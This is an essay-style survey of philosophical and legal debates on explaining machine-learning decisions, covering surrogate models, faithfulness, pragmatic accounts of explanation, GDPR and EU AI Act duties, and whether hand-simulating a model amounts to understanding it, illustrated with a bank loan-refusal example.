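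Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher on the principle but see an important difference between surrogates and scientific models. Physicists choose what to leave out of a simplified model, so they have a reasonable idea of when the omissions will matter. Nobody knows what a surrogate for a neural network has left out. This is a real difficulty, but neural networks are easier to study than gases in one respect. Researchers can observe a network exactly and intervene on any part of it, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note. They can therefore check a surrogate on as many inputs as they like, though they still have to know which inputs to check. The applicant has only a letter and can't check any.

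### Does understanding need truth at all?

Páez, in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, goes further than Fleisher. He argues that explanations in the traditional scientific sense must be true, and that nobody can give a true explanation of a particular decision by a deep neural network. He would therefore aim directly at understanding, which he thinks can rest on falsehoods. He uses the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "felicitous falsehoods" for models and idealisations that help people discern facts they otherwise could not. Knoks and Raleigh illustrate his view with an engineer who uses Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to understand why a bridge collapsed.

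In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares some surrogates to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and highly idealised. A toy surrogate explains a model's general behaviour, whereas LIME explains a single output. One of his examples is a small decision tree that researchers extracted from a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The forest classified patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. The small tree shows a patient that lower cholesterol and less tobacco together make a significant difference to how the forest classifies her.

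Páez doesn't think that toy surrogates fit either of the usual accounts of idealisation. In the first account, scientists simplify because they can't yet do the full calculation, and they hope to restore the detail later. Restoring all the detail to a surrogate would just recreate the original model. In the second account, which is close to Fleisher's, an idealisation keeps the factors that make a difference and drops or distorts the rest. But several surrogates can match a model equally well while using different variables, so Páez concludes that there is no special reason to think any one of them has identified those factors. He thinks surrogates are valuable for what people can do with them. A toy surrogate has to approximate the model "to a reasonable degree", and its makers have to test it on the people who will use it.

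Many surrogates can fit a model's outputs equally well, so the outputs alone don't settle which variables the model relies on, though something else might. Another of Páez's examples is a checklist for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only age and past failures to appear in court, and on data from 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 variables. That result is a good reason to replace the forests with the checklist, but it isn't evidence that the forests rely on those two variables.

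Those who hold that understanding requires truth think Páez's standard for it is too easy to meet. Knoks and Raleigh report that the philosopher Durán compares typical surrogates to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre but could still account for why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Nobody who relied on Ptolemy's astronomy understood why this happens, and Durán thinks people who rely on typical surrogates lack understanding in the same way. More moderate versions of the view require only an explanation's central claims to be true.

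Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard by also requiring an explanation to match the model's internal steps. To measure this match, one runs the explanation as an algorithm and compares its intermediate results with the network's activity, layer by layer. The surrogate for the bank's model would fail because nothing in it corresponds to squaring the debt. They can set this standard because they hold that a network that handles new inputs well contains structure that produces its outputs, so an explanation can be right or wrong about that structure. This offers an answer to Páez's point about competing surrogates, at least for people who can look inside the model.

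*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) takes a middle position called "bounded factivity", which means truth within limits that the explanation states. For example, "Debt counts twice as much as income" is false of the bank's model, but "For someone with a debt close to 45, debt counts about twice as much as income" is true. Much of the dispute disappears if people read surrogates as claims with limits like these, but then the explanation has to state the limits and the person has to notice them.

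### When the simplification hides what she needed

Now suppose the applicant was born abroad, and the model also requires applicants born abroad to score above 20 instead of 10. The bank writes that her debt is too high for her income. She pays off 3, which raises her score to 10.8, and applies again. The model rejects her again, although it would approve someone born locally with the same income and debt.

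The bank's letter was true, so requiring truth would not have prevented this. The letter even passes Sullivan's elimination test, because the applicant's first score of 5 is still too low when place of birth is removed.

Fleisher's account gives a more useful verdict because the verdict depends on the question asked. The applicant's place of birth did not affect the model's first refusal, so an explanation of that refusal can leave it out. It does affect how much debt she has to pay off and whether the bank treats her like other people. However, Fleisher's third condition allows an explanation to omit real causes and focus on those that interest the inquirer. The applicant would be very interested in the effect of her place of birth, but she has no reason to ask about it.

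Páez judges understanding by what a person can infer and do. The applicant wrongly infers that paying off 3 will be enough, so in this respect she does not understand the model. This seems right, but his two requirements for toy surrogates might not reveal the problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants were born abroad, and 20 of these score between 10 and 20. A toy surrogate that ignores place of birth gets only those 20 wrong. It agrees with the model on 98% of all applicants, but on only 60% of those born abroad. It could also do well in user tests if nobody included a question about place of birth.

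Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard is the most likely to bring the problem to light, because a full account of the model's steps has to include the one that raises the threshold. This holds even if place of birth is not among the inputs and the model infers it from, say, a postcode. They give three tests for whether a pattern of internal activity represents a property:

- The pattern has to carry information about the property.
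- The model has to use that information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at its task.
- Researchers have to be able to make the model mistake one case for another. Here they would copy activity from an applicant born abroad into the processing of one born locally, and see whether the model applies the higher threshold.

Their standard also has a gap, because it requires a close match over a chosen set of data. If that set contains very few people born abroad, an explanation without the extra step can still match closely on average.

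People can also exploit such gaps. Sullivan cites work by Slack and colleagues, who got LIME and SHAP to produce explanations that hid the variable most important to the model's decisions.

### How much error, and who decides?

The 98% figure shows why an overall error rate is a poor guide. An explanation can be badly wrong about the trainee without harming the applicant, while a small error can matter to her if it changes the predicted decision. Suppose she was born locally and pays off 2.55. The surrogate gives her 10.1 and predicts approval, but the model gives her 9.96 and refuses her. The same error would be harmless if the bank advised her to pay off 3.

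The tolerable amount of error depends on what the explanation is for. Sullivan suggests that someone debugging a model may be content with the most probable reason for a decision, while a person affected by the decision may want the actual one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise think that an explanation can be less precise when it is used for crude interventions than when it is used to guarantee that a system is safe. They add that people have to choose how to measure precision.

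A rough explanation seems to be good enough for some purposes. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists used a model to help find lung lesions on chest X-rays. The teams of radiologists and model were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the model's output came with highlighted areas on the image than when it didn't. Hatherley and colleagues also acknowledge studies in which explanations made such teams perform worse. Even when diagnoses improve, that doesn't show that the radiologists understood the model.

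For other purposes, no explanation of a model is enough, however faithful it is. In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that whether an explanation is "faithful enough" depends on the argument it has to support, and that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model would not show how the world works. For example, a perfect explanation of the pneumonia model would not show whether asthma protects anyone, and doctors would need evidence from outside the model to find out.

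If the inquirer's purpose determines how much error is tolerable, she should have the main say. In practice the bank usually chooses the method, and it may prefer explanations that make it look fair. Sullivan warns of "fairwashing", in which misleading explanations lead people to trust a model too much. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people's tendency to over-trust explanations leaves them vulnerable even to ones that follow best practice, and demonstrate the problem in a user study. Tekkesinoglu (2026) points out in *When Explanations Deceive* that explanations can also mislead unintentionally because of a method's limits.

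The applicant can't decide whether to tolerate an error that she doesn't suspect. Someone with access to the model has to look for it on her behalf. In Páez's scheme, this is the job of "examiners" who check for unlawful criteria. They could rerun the model on everyone born abroad, changing only the place of birth. This would reverse 20 decisions, but not the applicant's first refusal.

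## Must an explanation be understandable to the person who asked for it?

Suppose the bank answers the applicant's request with a printout of every weight in its model and every step of arithmetic that led to her score. The printout is correct, but she can't follow any of it. Some philosophers would count it as an explanation that she doesn't understand. Others would deny that the bank has explained anything to her. On an intermediate view, she doesn't have to follow the printout herself, provided that competent people can and she has good reason to rely on them.

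### Explanations that nobody has to follow

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that something is an explanation because of how it relates to the facts, whether or not it helps anyone. They think that researchers who write about neural networks have overlooked decades of work on scientific explanation. They take four well-known accounts from that work, none of which makes an audience's understanding a condition:

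- **Deductive-nomological.** One deduces the event from premises that include a law of nature or something like one. A steel ball on a table moves because magnetic fields attract ferrous metals and someone has brought a magnet close. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out this account in the late 1940s.
- **Inductive-statistical.** Hempel added this account for laws that give only probabilities. A mutated *BRCA1* gene makes breast cancer more likely, and this explains why a patient with the mutation has the disease.
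- **Causal-mechanical.** One shows how the event fits into a web of causes. Noise cancellation works because one sound wave meets another with the opposite phase.
- **New mechanist.** One identifies the parts and activities that regularly bring the thing about, with no gaps, as a biology textbook does for the making of proteins.

Erasmus and colleagues then argue that added complexity never makes a phenomenon less explainable. Suppose a conclusion follows from a law *L* and some observations. If *L* is replaced with a hundred smaller laws that together entail it, the argument is much harder to read, but the conclusion still follows, so it is still a deductive-nomological explanation. They argue the same for the other three accounts of explanation. In their view, added complexity may make an explanation worse, or even bad, but it doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

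Erasmus and colleagues argue that the outputs of a huge network are as explainable as anything else, and that any loss as models grow is in how well people understand them. If they are right, many researchers misdescribe a well-known trade-off when they say that models with better predictions are less explainable because they are more complex.

On this view, there is a strong case that the bank's printout is an explanation, since the refusal follows from the model's formula and the applicant's figures. The printout also fits the causal and mechanistic accounts, because it lists every part and every step. Those accounts don't need laws, so they avoid the possible objection that the formula of a single bank's model isn't much like a law of nature.

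The position is attractive if we compare explanations to mathematical proofs. Whether an argument is a proof doesn't depend on whether a student can follow it or how clearly a teacher presents it. If explanations are like proofs, the applicant's trouble with the printout comes from her own understanding and the way the bank presented it, and the printout may still be an explanation.

Some philosophers hold an "ontic" view of explanation. In Carl Craver's version, which Erasmus and colleagues discuss, explanations are the physical things that do the causing rather than texts, so nobody can call them good or bad. Every neural network would then have an explanation simply because it exists. Erasmus and colleagues think this makes explanations too easy to come by, because people who call for explainable models want someone to give them an account, which can be right or wrong.

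The applicant lacks what Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation, which is an explanation produced from the original one that is easier to understand. An interpretation can cover all or part of the original, concern one output or the model's general behaviour, and be equivalent to the original or approximate it.

### Explaining as something one does for somebody

Other philosophers start from the person who explains. Peter Achinstein analysed explaining as an act in which a speaker intends to make something understandable. Bas van Fraassen treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and held that the question's context determines which contrast the asker has in mind and what counts as relevant. On such views, a bank explains badly if it sends someone a correct printout that they can't use.

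Nyrup and Robinson (2022), in *Explanatory pragmatism*, develop this approach for medical AI. They note that one fact often has several valid explanations. A cheetah can run at 120 kilometres per hour because of its muscles and metabolism, because it lives by hunting fast prey, or because of the series of species from which it descends. A vet, an ecologist and a historian of evolution would each find a different one of these the best. Nyrup and Robinson therefore define explainability relative to an audience and a purpose. In a given conversation, a phenomenon is explainable to an audience to the extent that some explainer can give them information that lets them draw the inferences they need for the purposes at issue. Each part of this definition matters:

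- **The conversation.** Someone who calls a model explainable has particular purposes in mind, and two people who disagree about whether it is explainable may only have different purposes.
- **The phenomenon.** It can be one output, a whole model, or the larger system that contains the model.
- **The explainer.** A developer at the bank may be able to explain a score that a clerk can't. The explainer can also be software.
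- **The audience.** The same model can be explainable to an analyst and not to the applicant.
- **"To the extent".** Explainability comes in degrees.
- **The information.** It only has to work in suitable conditions, where the audience pays attention and makes an effort. If the applicant throws the letter away unread, that doesn't make it a bad explanation.
- **The inferences.** Facts alone are not enough. A person might have read that computers need a hard disk and that heat damages components. If they can't use this to work out why their own computer has stopped, we would hesitate to say that they understand computers.
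- **The purposes.** A man who keeps food fresh in his fridge may say that he understands it. When it breaks, he says that he doesn't, and wishes his friend Jill were there. The purpose has changed from using the fridge to repairing it.

In the last example, Jill understands the fridge, in the sense that matters there, if she is able to repair it, even if she has no interest in doing so. For Nyrup and Robinson, the relevant purposes are those of the people discussing the explanation, and the audience may not share them. Zednik and others start instead from what each kind of stakeholder wants to know.

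This difference matters for the applicant who was born abroad and had no reason to ask whether that counted against her. A regulator might still want to know whether the bank's model is explainable to applicants for the purpose of challenging discrimination. For that purpose, she has to be able to infer that the model set her a higher threshold, whether or not she is curious about it. A definition based only on her own questions would leave this out. But under the broader definition, someone else may decide what she needs to know. Nyrup and Robinson don't say which purposes should win. They think people should argue about that openly instead of hiding it in a dispute over what a good explanation is.

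They also list five things that can get in the way. The explainer may keep the information secret, the audience may not know the vocabulary, or the information may be too complex to reason with. The audience may also be unable to connect it with anything they know about the world, or may lack the background knowledge to draw conclusions from it. The applicant's printout fails on vocabulary and complexity, but a very simple rule can fail too. Suppose a model predicts traffic jams at a junction whenever there is activity in a certain group of pixels from the city's cameras:

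- If the pixels are scattered over several cameras, the rule means nothing to us.
- If they all show the turn-off to a main road that leads to the junction, we can see how the model does it. We can also ask whether it will stay reliable when roadworks divert the traffic.
- If they show a car park in another part of the city, we know what the model responds to but not why that should predict a jam.

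The rule is equally short and equally accurate in all three cases.

#### A model that its developers called interpretable

Nyrup and Robinson apply their definition to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within a year. In a test on new data, the model was right for 88% of patients. Eight patients in the test recovered even though doctors had scored them below the legal threshold at which a family may withdraw life support, and the model had predicted recovery for seven of them.

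The model's developers said that it had "good interpretability". It is a weighted sum of only nine inputs, which represent clinical facts or activity in known brain areas and networks, and earlier studies had linked some of those areas to consciousness. Nyrup and Robinson reply that nobody can assess this claim until someone specifies an audience and a purpose. The model is plausibly very explainable to neuroscientists who want to compare it with earlier findings. A family deciding about life support needs to infer something else, such as how likely the model is to be wrong about a patient like theirs, and the nine weights don't show that.

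#### The 2026 revision

The 2022 definition describes an explainer who conveys information to an audience. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0* (Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues, 2026) revises this, arguing that explanation is an interaction rather than a transfer of information. It analyses explanation as an activity that people carry out with particular goals and tools in a particular setting. Its three cases concern methods that score each input's contribution to an output, the design of an interface, and classroom lessons about AI. The paper concludes that the quality of an explanation depends both on technical properties such as faithfulness and on how well the explanation fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts.

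In the loan case, the revision shifts the focus from the bank's letter to how the applicant can interact with the bank. She might use a web page to change her debt and see how the score changes, or talk to a clerk who notices what she has misunderstood. Watson and Floridi's explanation game already had repeated rounds of questions, but Nyrup and colleagues also include the tools and the setting. The change is fairly small, because the earlier version already allowed that the best remedy might be to simplify the model or teach the audience. It does make explanations harder to assess in advance, because reading the letter is not enough to judge the interaction.

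#### How much of the disagreement is about words?

Much of the disagreement is about terminology. Nyrup and Robinson would use "explanation" for what Erasmus and colleagues call an interpretation. The cheetah example doesn't settle the matter, because a defender of the objective view can say that people choose which question to ask, the facts determine the answer, and the three explanations correctly answer three different questions.

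The choice of word matters when one party must give another an explanation. If the printout is an explanation, the bank has met its obligation. Anyone who takes the objective view but thinks the applicant deserves more has to say that the bank should also give her an interpretation.

### Her concepts, her goals and the model's own steps

An explanation can depend on the person who asked for it in two ways. It can use only concepts she already has, and it can cover only what she needs for her purpose. Both seem to conflict with the wish for explanations that are simply true of the model.

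Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view is a good test, because they want explanations in interpretability research to be ontic, meaning that they should describe what is really there, not that they must be physical things. They compare the features inside a network to subatomic particles, which researchers have to posit and discover. On their view, a network that handles new inputs well has an "ur-explanation", an idealised account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They argue that each model has only one such account. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches this account, so its faithfulness doesn't depend on anything about the person who asked for it.

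When several descriptions of a model are faithful, the choice between them can depend on which concepts the inquirer knows. For example, we can describe the network that adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by 113 in at least two ways. A mathematician might want its algorithm in sines and cosines. Someone who has forgotten trigonometry could think of a clock with 113 marks and a hand that turns by one amount for the first number and by another for the second. (The network uses five such clocks, which run at different speeds.) Both descriptions match the rotations that the network computes. A description that gets the network's steps wrong is unfaithful, however easy the inquirer finds it.

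Similarly, the inquirer's goal determines which part of the account she needs and in how much detail, but not what the network does. So both kinds of relativity are compatible with ontic explanations, as long as they affect only the choice among true descriptions of the model.

However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi also describe explanations as compressions that help people understand, so their definition does depend on an audience, though they don't mean the loan applicant. Their "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise. They think their whole field would be intractable if it were false. For research, it would be enough if a few specialists could understand those algorithms after years of work. That would help the applicant only if she could benefit from what the specialists understand.

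### Relying on people who understand

It would be strange to demand that a physicist's explanation be understandable to everyone who asks for it. Very few people could say how data from a particle accelerator show that the Higgs boson exists, or what data would have led physicists to conclude that it doesn't. The rest of us still say that scientists understand such things. We have some grounds for this, because physicists can teach their subject to newcomers, check one another's work, and produce results that outsiders can see, such as working reactors and radiation therapy.

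Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, make a related proposal for medicine, which has long used treatments that worked before anyone knew why. They doubt that explanations of individual outputs give doctors much reason to rely on a model. Such explanations often come from a second piece of software, which the doctor also has to trust. They also tend to suit engineers, so a lay person needs "an explanation for the explanation". High accuracy in tests isn't enough either. Google's model for detecting diabetic eye disease from photographs was about 90% accurate on the centred, well-lit images its developers used. In clinics, many images were blurred or dark, so the model often couldn't read them and became a burden to the nurses.

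Theunissen and Browning recommend "institutional explanations", from which a doctor learns who built the system and for what purpose, how its makers tested it in the field, whether they involved the people who would use it, and who checks it for bias over time. They borrow a comparison from Helen Nissenbaum: a surgeon's consent form works because patients already trust medicine as an institution, with its long training, certification and peer oversight, and the form itself doesn't create that trust.

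A doctor who knows that developers trained a skin-cancer model mostly on pictures of light skin can infer that it is less reliable for patients with darker skin, without knowing anything about its weights. There is also some evidence that clinicians want such information. Nyrup and Robinson describe a project in which Sendak and colleagues put a model for detecting sepsis into use. The clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its makers had validated it, and which decisions it could support. They weren't interested in what had caused the sepsis, because the treatment was the same whatever the cause.

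The comparison with physics fails in two ways. Physicists understand physics, whereas the developers of the largest language models can give only partial explanations of what those models do. If nobody understands a model, an institutional explanation can still give people a reason to rely on it, but that reason would be the model's track record rather than anyone's understanding. A model may also never attract specialists. People devote their careers to the laws of nature, but few would do the same for one lender's scoring model, even if it were simple enough to understand.

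The applicant has a more serious problem. Theunissen and Browning write about doctors who have to decide whether to use a system and who want the right diagnosis, as their patients do. The applicant has to decide what to do about a refusal, and her interests conflict with the bank's. A certificate that independent experts have examined the model might give her good reason to believe that it treated her correctly, but she couldn't learn from it how much debt to pay off. She can rely on others instead of understanding the model herself when her question is whether to trust it, but not when she needs to draw inferences about her own case.

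### Does whatever persuades someone count?

There is an obvious objection to judging an explanation by whether it works for the person who asked for it. Suppose a man who distrusts vaccines asks why a model predicts that a new vaccine will protect him. The honest answer involves trial data, statistics and biology, and he might stop reading after a page. A faked video in which his late mother begs him to get vaccinated could convince him in a minute, so by that standard the video seems to be the better explanation.

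The natural reply is that an explanation should suit the person's abilities, which is different from satisfying him. We can test this by asking what he can infer afterwards. Suppose that in a trial 100 of 10,000 unvaccinated people caught the disease, compared with 10 of 10,000 vaccinated people. If someone tells him this in words he knows, he can work out that the vaccine prevented about nine in ten infections. He can also see that if both groups had had 100 cases, the trial would have given no reason to expect protection. The video doesn't help him answer any new questions of this kind, so although it satisfies him, he has learned nothing from it about why the model made its prediction.

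Nyrup and Robinson would add that people can use explanations to manipulate only because explanations are normally meant to produce understanding, just as lies work only because people normally expect the truth. But the video does allow one inference, that the prediction is right, and the man needs no other if the only purpose is to get him vaccinated. Read literally, their definition seems to count the video as an explanation.

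Nyrup and Robinson accept that a false explanation can be a good one when truth is not among its purposes. In their example, a model predicts that a patient will not come out of a coma, and the relatives, who believe in astrology, ask why. If the only purpose were to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, true or not, information about the position of the stars would be a good explanation. Nyrup and Robinson say that this is less alarming than it sounds, because a standard can depend on context without allowing everything. A man of 180 centimetres is tall for a miner and short for a basketball player, but it doesn't follow that anyone can be called tall in any company. Truth is one of the purposes of nearly every medical conversation, and in those conversations astrology fails. If a doctor really did aim only at a coherent story, one could criticise that aim as paternalistic and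 possibly manipulative. Nyrup and Robinson prefer to have that ethical argument directly, and they want to leave room for the view that a meaningful story may matter more than accuracy to someone who is dying.

Truth can't be the whole difference, though. Suppose the man's mother is alive, works as a nurse and sincerely recommends the vaccine. Nothing in her video is false, but it still doesn't explain the prediction. Nyrup and Robinson's account of a good explanation offers a better clue, because it requires that the audience be able to draw the inferences *competently*. The man's inferences are competent only if they would change when the facts change. If the vaccine were useless, an equally moving video would convince him just as well, but the trial figures would be different, so they wouldn't.

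With this condition the reply to the objection succeeds, but the pragmatic view has to adopt an important part of the objective one. The man's abilities still determine how someone should put the explanation to him, but whether his inferences track the facts isn't up to him or anyone else in the conversation. The pragmatic view also can no longer count the astrologers' story as an explanation, since they could have read the same story in the stars whatever the model had done. This seems right. A story that consoles the relatives may be worth telling them, but it is clearer to call it comfort than explanation.

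By this condition, the nurse's recommendation does not explain the prediction, but it can give the man a good reason to rely on the vaccine if nurses tend to know which vaccines work.

### What law and standards require

In the European Union, the main rules on what companies must explain to people are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 12 requires companies to present this information concisely and intelligibly, in clear and plain language. Mondaq's *What constitutes meaningful information about automated decisionmaking* quotes regulatory guidance that "complexity is no excuse" for failing to inform people.

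An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. The firm behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, didn't give her meaningful information about it, and an Austrian court ruled that this infringed the GDPR. In a later dispute, a court in Vienna asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the firm had to provide. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (case C-203/22).

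The CJEU ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* observes that this goes further than earlier guidelines. Under those guidelines, companies were expected to find simple ways to convey the rationale or the criteria for a decision, but didn't necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. Under the ruling, disclosing the algorithm would not be enough by itself.

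The judgment also indicates what would be enough. The customer should be able to understand which of her personal data the firm used, and the Court of Justice of the European Union refers to information about how far different data would have led to a different result, which answers a what-if question. The Court's press release summarises the requirement as an explanation that enables her "to understand and challenge the automated decision". This is close to Nyrup and Robinson's definition, with challenging the decision as the purpose. It doesn't refute Erasmus and colleagues, who could say that the law requires an interpretation as well as an explanation, but it does mean that a bank in the EU can't meet its duty by handing over a printout.

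The rules are less clear about whether the customer herself has to understand the explanation. The right belongs to an individual, and the Court describes what that individual must be able to do. However, in transparency guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities interpret "intelligible" as intelligible to an average member of the intended audience. These positions are compatible if the explanation has to address the customer's own data and decision but only has to be worded for an average customer.

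#### The EU AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives people a separate right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, if the decision relied on a "high-risk" AI system. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86*, from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, the duty to explain falls on the organisation that used the system to make the decision, not the company that built it. In the loan case, that is the bank, even if it bought the model from someone else. The Act doesn't specify whether the explanation must be clear to the actual person affected or to an average person.

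It is less clear when this right begins. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems. The list of postponed provisions, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, doesn't include Article 86, so on paper the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk because of their use, for instance in employment or in access to essential services, start on 2 December 2027. The most natural reading is that nobody can make much use of Article 86 before then.

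Even after that date, the amended Act will not apply to operators of high-risk systems that were already in use unless the systems later undergo significant changes in design. A bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged may therefore have no duty to its applicants under Article 86, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

#### NIST's "meaningful" principle

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has proposed four principles, which are not law. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) set them out in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*: a system should supply evidence or reasons for its outputs, its explanations should be "meaningful", they should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design. A system satisfies the "meaningful" principle if the intended recipient understands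 its explanations. Accuracy is a separate principle, so the recipient may understand an explanation that is false, or fail to understand one that is accurate, as would happen with the printout.

Phillips and colleagues are inconsistent about who the recipient of an explanation is. Their summary refers to "individual users", and they note that what a person finds meaningful depends on her prior knowledge and changes as she gains experience. Elsewhere they refer to "intended consumers" and recommend thinking in terms of groups, such as developers and end-users. They admit that nobody has yet settled how to measure whether an explanation is meaningful to different audiences.

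The report's opening example shows how easily the measurement could go wrong. One of the writers' fathers had cancer, and his oncologist explained the disease and the treatment options. The doctor's bedside manner "won over" the father, who felt like a partner and trusted the treatment. The explanation may well have been good, but his trust isn't evidence of that, since the man with the faked video was won over too. The principle requires the recipient to understand, and checking that would mean asking what the father could infer about his treatment.

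| Standard | Who has to understand | Actual or average person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Articles 12 and 15 | The person whom the decision concerns | The right is individual, but the 2018 guidelines use an average member of the audience |
| Case C-203/22 | The same person, well enough to challenge the decision | The content must concern her own data; the Court sets no test of her personal comprehension |
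| AI Act, Article 86 | Anyone whom the decision significantly affects | Not specified |
| NIST's "meaningful" principle | The intended recipient | Sometimes individuals, sometimes groups |

One practical reason to prefer an average reader is that a bank sending thousands of letters can test them on a sample of customers beforehand, but it can't find out what each recipient knows. If 90 customers in 100 understand its standard letter, the letter passes the average-reader test, though for the other ten it is not much better than the printout. A stricter test would be feasible if those ten could ask the bank questions, because the bank could learn from their questions what each of them understands.

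## Does running a model yourself make you understand it?

A printout of every weight and step in a model is useless to an applicant who can't follow it. But suppose she is good at arithmetic and has plenty of time. She does each multiplication and addition with her own figures and arrives at the bank's score. Does she now understand the model?

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through its calculations in a reasonable time, and he counts this as one form of transparency. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so he thinks a compact neural network can be more transparent than a weighted sum of thousands of variables. He also notes that a model can be easy to run but too big to take in. For example, a decision tree may have thousands of branches, even though any one input follows only a short path through them. Lipton treats simulatability as necessary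 for full understanding, which leaves open whether it is enough.

### A network small enough to run by hand

Here is a complete neural network. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and two units in the middle, *h*₁ and *h*₂:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

output = *h*₁ − 2 × *h*₂

The function max(0, …) replaces any negative number with zero. Many large networks use the same function between their layers.

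| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who can add and subtract can fill in this table in a minute. They will have run the whole model correctly on all four inputs, but they may not have noticed that the output is 1 when exactly one input is on. If they did notice, they may have seen the pattern in the last column without understanding how the network produces it. *h*₁ is the number of inputs that are on, and *h*₂ is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. Subtracting *h*₂ twice therefore brings the output back to 0 when both are on.

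Suppose we change the 2 in the last formula to a 1. Someone who knows only the table has to fill it in again, but someone who knows what *h*₂ does can see that it now cancels only half of the count when both inputs are on. The network then outputs 1 in that case too, so it detects whether at least one input is on.

Nobody could complete a full table by hand for a larger model. Running a network takes roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million weights. At one operation a second, without sleep, a person would need 248 million seconds, or about eight years, to work out a single output from a one-word prompt. Such models fail Lipton's test. The tiny network passes it easily, but a person can still run it without seeing what it does, so lack of time isn't the only obstacle.

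### A proof that explains very little

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trace of a model on one input the "straightforward explanation" of its output. Every neural network has one for every input. They point out that it is also a formal proof. For the last row of the table, it goes like this:

1. 1 + 1 = 2, so *h*₁ = 2.
2. 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so *h*₂ = 1.
3. 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, so the output is 0.

Each line follows from the network's formulas and the lines above it, so nobody who accepts the formulas can reasonably doubt the result. In the same way, the bank's printout proves that its model gives the applicant her score. If she suspected the bank of making the number up, the printout would show that it hadn't.

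This doesn't make it a good explanation, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree. A proof can establish that something is true without explaining why. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic tool they also discuss, are an extreme case. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look the same to him, have different colours. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and she says whether he swapped them. If she couldn't tell the balls apart, her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend has very strong evidence that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know what the difference looks like.

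A trace shows every step of the model's computation, so a patient reader might extract an explanation from it. But someone who has only checked the arithmetic is certain of the output and may still be unable to say what it depended on.

### The case for running the model

If understanding shows in what a person can infer and do, though, someone who can run the model seems very well placed to understand it. The philosopher James Woodward holds that explanations let people answer what-if questions. Building on this, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski hold that understanding something means being able to draw correct what-if inferences about it. Inferences a person draws with outside aids, such as diagrams or computer models, can count. Páez's later work adopts their view for machine learning.

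A person who can run a model on any input can answer every what-if question about its inputs. If she can also edit a copy and run that, she can answer every what-if question about its parts. Her answers will be exactly right, while a surrogate's answers are not guaranteed to be. The applicant born abroad paid off 3 and was refused a second time. If she had been able to run the model on her record with the smaller debt, she would have known beforehand that 3 was not enough, even if she never suspected that her place of birth mattered.

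Being able to run a model yourself is a real advantage, and it may be enough for someone with one practical question. It is less clear that it amounts to understanding. In Watson and Floridi's explanation game, Bob can run the model from the start. If being able to run a model were the same as understanding it, he could give Alice the model without explaining anything further.

A defender might say that Alice would then be relying on a machine, whereas a person who does the arithmetic by hand is relying on herself. Running a model yourself is therefore the hard case, because nobody can object that the answers aren't your own.

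### Seeing consequences without calculating

In 2005, Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed a test that separates the two people with the tiny network. They argue that a theory is intelligible to scientists if those scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. One of their examples is the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules. A physicist can see without a formula that heating a gas in a closed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. De Regt and Dieks add that intelligibility depends on the scientists' skills as well as on the theory, so a theory can be intelligible to one group and not to another.

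They meant the test for scientific theories, but it also applies to models. The person who knows what *h*₂ does passes, because she can say roughly what will happen if someone weakens or removes that unit. The person who knows only the table doesn't pass, because she has to do another calculation to get each of the same answers.

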